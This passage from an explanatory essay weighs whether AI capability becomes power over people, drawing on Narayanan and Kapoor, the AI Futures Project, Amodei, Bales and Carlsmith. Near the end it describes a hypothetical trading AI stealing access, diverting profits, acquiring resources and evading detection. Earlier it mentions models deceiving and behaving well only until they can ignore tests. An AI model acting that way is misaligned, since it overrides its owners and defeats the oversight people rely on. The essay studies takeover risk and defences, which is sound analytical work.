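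But if we can infer little about machines from differences among people, we can't use those differences to support the claim that intelligence brings power either. The remaining evidence is the comparison between species, where humans are the one dramatic example. Humans differ from other apes in reasoning, language, imitation and cooperation all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these gave humans their power. AlphaGo Zero doesn't provide the missing evidence, because winning at Go gave it no power over anyone.

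Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a country's average test score predicts its success much better than a person's score predicts their income, because intelligent people make their neighbours more productive. If Jones is right, a population of intelligent machines could matter far more than the figures for individuals suggest. However, the national data are poor, and richer countries may score higher because they have better schools and health care.

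### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose dropping the word "intelligence" from the debate. They distinguish between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that power must increase with them.

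Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people decide what AI may control. Before a system makes important decisions, its users will expect it to prove reliable in less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory. Institutions are also slow to change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity had hardly raised productivity, because factories first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work done in them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a machine couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

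They also expect people to use AI to keep up with AI. They think a machine is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have its help. But they acknowledge that a chess player working with a program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. Someone who relies on a machine in this way has its power only as long as it does what they want.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals are slow to approve software, but 76 per cent of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and AI companies have already been quick to adopt their own systems.

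Fast adoption gives AI influence, but not yet power against opposition. A doctor who asks a model to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer. Influence becomes power when people stop checking the system's answers, or when they depend on it so much that withdrawing it would cause serious harm.

The two sides disagree most about whether good behaviour in small tasks predicts good behaviour in large ones. A system with aims of its own might behave well until it had enough control to ignore the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it too. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to espionage. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still worry that their own employees might be spies, because security measures alone can't stop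 a capable insider. If machines become much more capable than the people who test them, this comparison fits better than one with factory electricity.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled people already do both nearly as well as possible. If they are right, two of Bostrom's superpowers, strategy and social manipulation, would be much weaker than he supposed.

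The AI Futures Project accepts that every task has some ceiling but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. The group compares placing the limit at today's best result to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and guessing that this is the speed of light. The best forecasters in 1980 were pundits. Researchers have since found better individuals, formed them into teams and improved the way they combine opinions, so anyone who had declared a limit at an earlier stage would have been wrong.

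So far the forecasting results fit both positions, since the best AI systems have tied with ten professionals but not clearly beaten them. Persuasion is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor note that common tests measure only whether people believe a claim or will give a £20 bonus to charity. Success on these tests doesn't show that a machine could persuade a guard to open a vault.

### Returns to intelligence

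Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between these two in 2024. He borrows a concept from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots adds little. Amodei proposes treating intelligence in the same way and asking how much more of it would help with a given task. He names five factors that can hold a very intelligent system back:

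- the speed of the outside world, because cells grow and machines run at their own pace;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where experiments can't yet decide between rival theories;
- complexity and chaos, which make some things unpredictable;
- people, including their laws, habits and willingness to take part in a trial;
- the laws of physics.

Suppose a research project needs 40 experiments in sequence, and each takes three weeks in the laboratory and three weeks of analysis and planning, for a total of 240 weeks. A machine that did the analysis and planning instantly would still need 120 weeks for the laboratory work. If it also chose its experiments so well that ten were enough, the project would take 30 weeks. If it then invented a method that cut the laboratory work from three weeks to three days per experiment, it could finish in about a month.

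The example shows why Amodei separates the short run, when the other factors severely limit intelligence, from the long run, when intelligence overcomes many of them. He expects high returns in biology, where he thinks more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. Amodei also observes that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. That evidence is weaker, because a scientist who has made one discovery usually gets more money, better equipment and better students for the next.

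His fourth factor, people, differs from the rest because its effect depends on whether a system respects the law. A system that does has to wait for permission to run a medical trial, while one that didn't would be held back only as far as someone could enforce the rules. The limits on useful AI therefore don't all apply to dangerous AI, though the speed of cells and the lack of data would slow both.

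### Naming the steps

Brock thinks the gorilla comparison makes people imagine being helpless without giving them an argument. To make it an argument, he writes, someone has to identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how that would give it power over people who may resist. He objects to speakers who go from saying a machine is better at a task to saying it is generally smarter, and then to saying it is a being that pursues its own future, as if these were one claim.

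The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do many things, from "power over", the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A machine that designs medicines gains the first kind without taking anything from anybody. The gorilla comparison depends on the second kind, on a vast scale. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

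The steps are easier to see in an example. Suppose a company uses an AI system to trade on financial markets. For this to end in power for the system, all of the following would have to happen:

1. The system trades better than its competitors, which have AI systems too.
2. Someone gives it an account and lets it act without approval, or it steals the access.
3. It uses the profits for purposes that the company didn't choose.
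4. It turns the money into things that matter, such as computers, factories or loyal staff.
5. The company, the banks, the police and other AI systems fail to notice, or notice too late to reverse it.
6. Gains like these add up until people can no longer take control back.

The evidence is strongest for the first step, because machines already beat the best people at several demanding tasks. Companies are willingly supplying the second. A theoretical argument, instrumental convergence, supports the third, but it doesn't show how often real systems will seek power. There is very little evidence about the last two, which depend on how well people and institutions defend themselves.

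Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a similar chain of six premises. They start with people building capable systems that can plan, continue with strong incentives to use those systems and the difficulty of making them safe, and end with the claims that humans would permanently lose control and that this would be a catastrophe. Multiplying his estimates gave about a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He published that figure in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later.

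An outcome that depends on many steps can look less likely than it is if the same cause affects several of them. A system that was far better than people at strategy would be more likely to obtain access, spend its money well and avoid detection. Better security and closer supervision would make several steps less likely at once, and people, unlike gorillas, can put these defences in place before the systems arrive.
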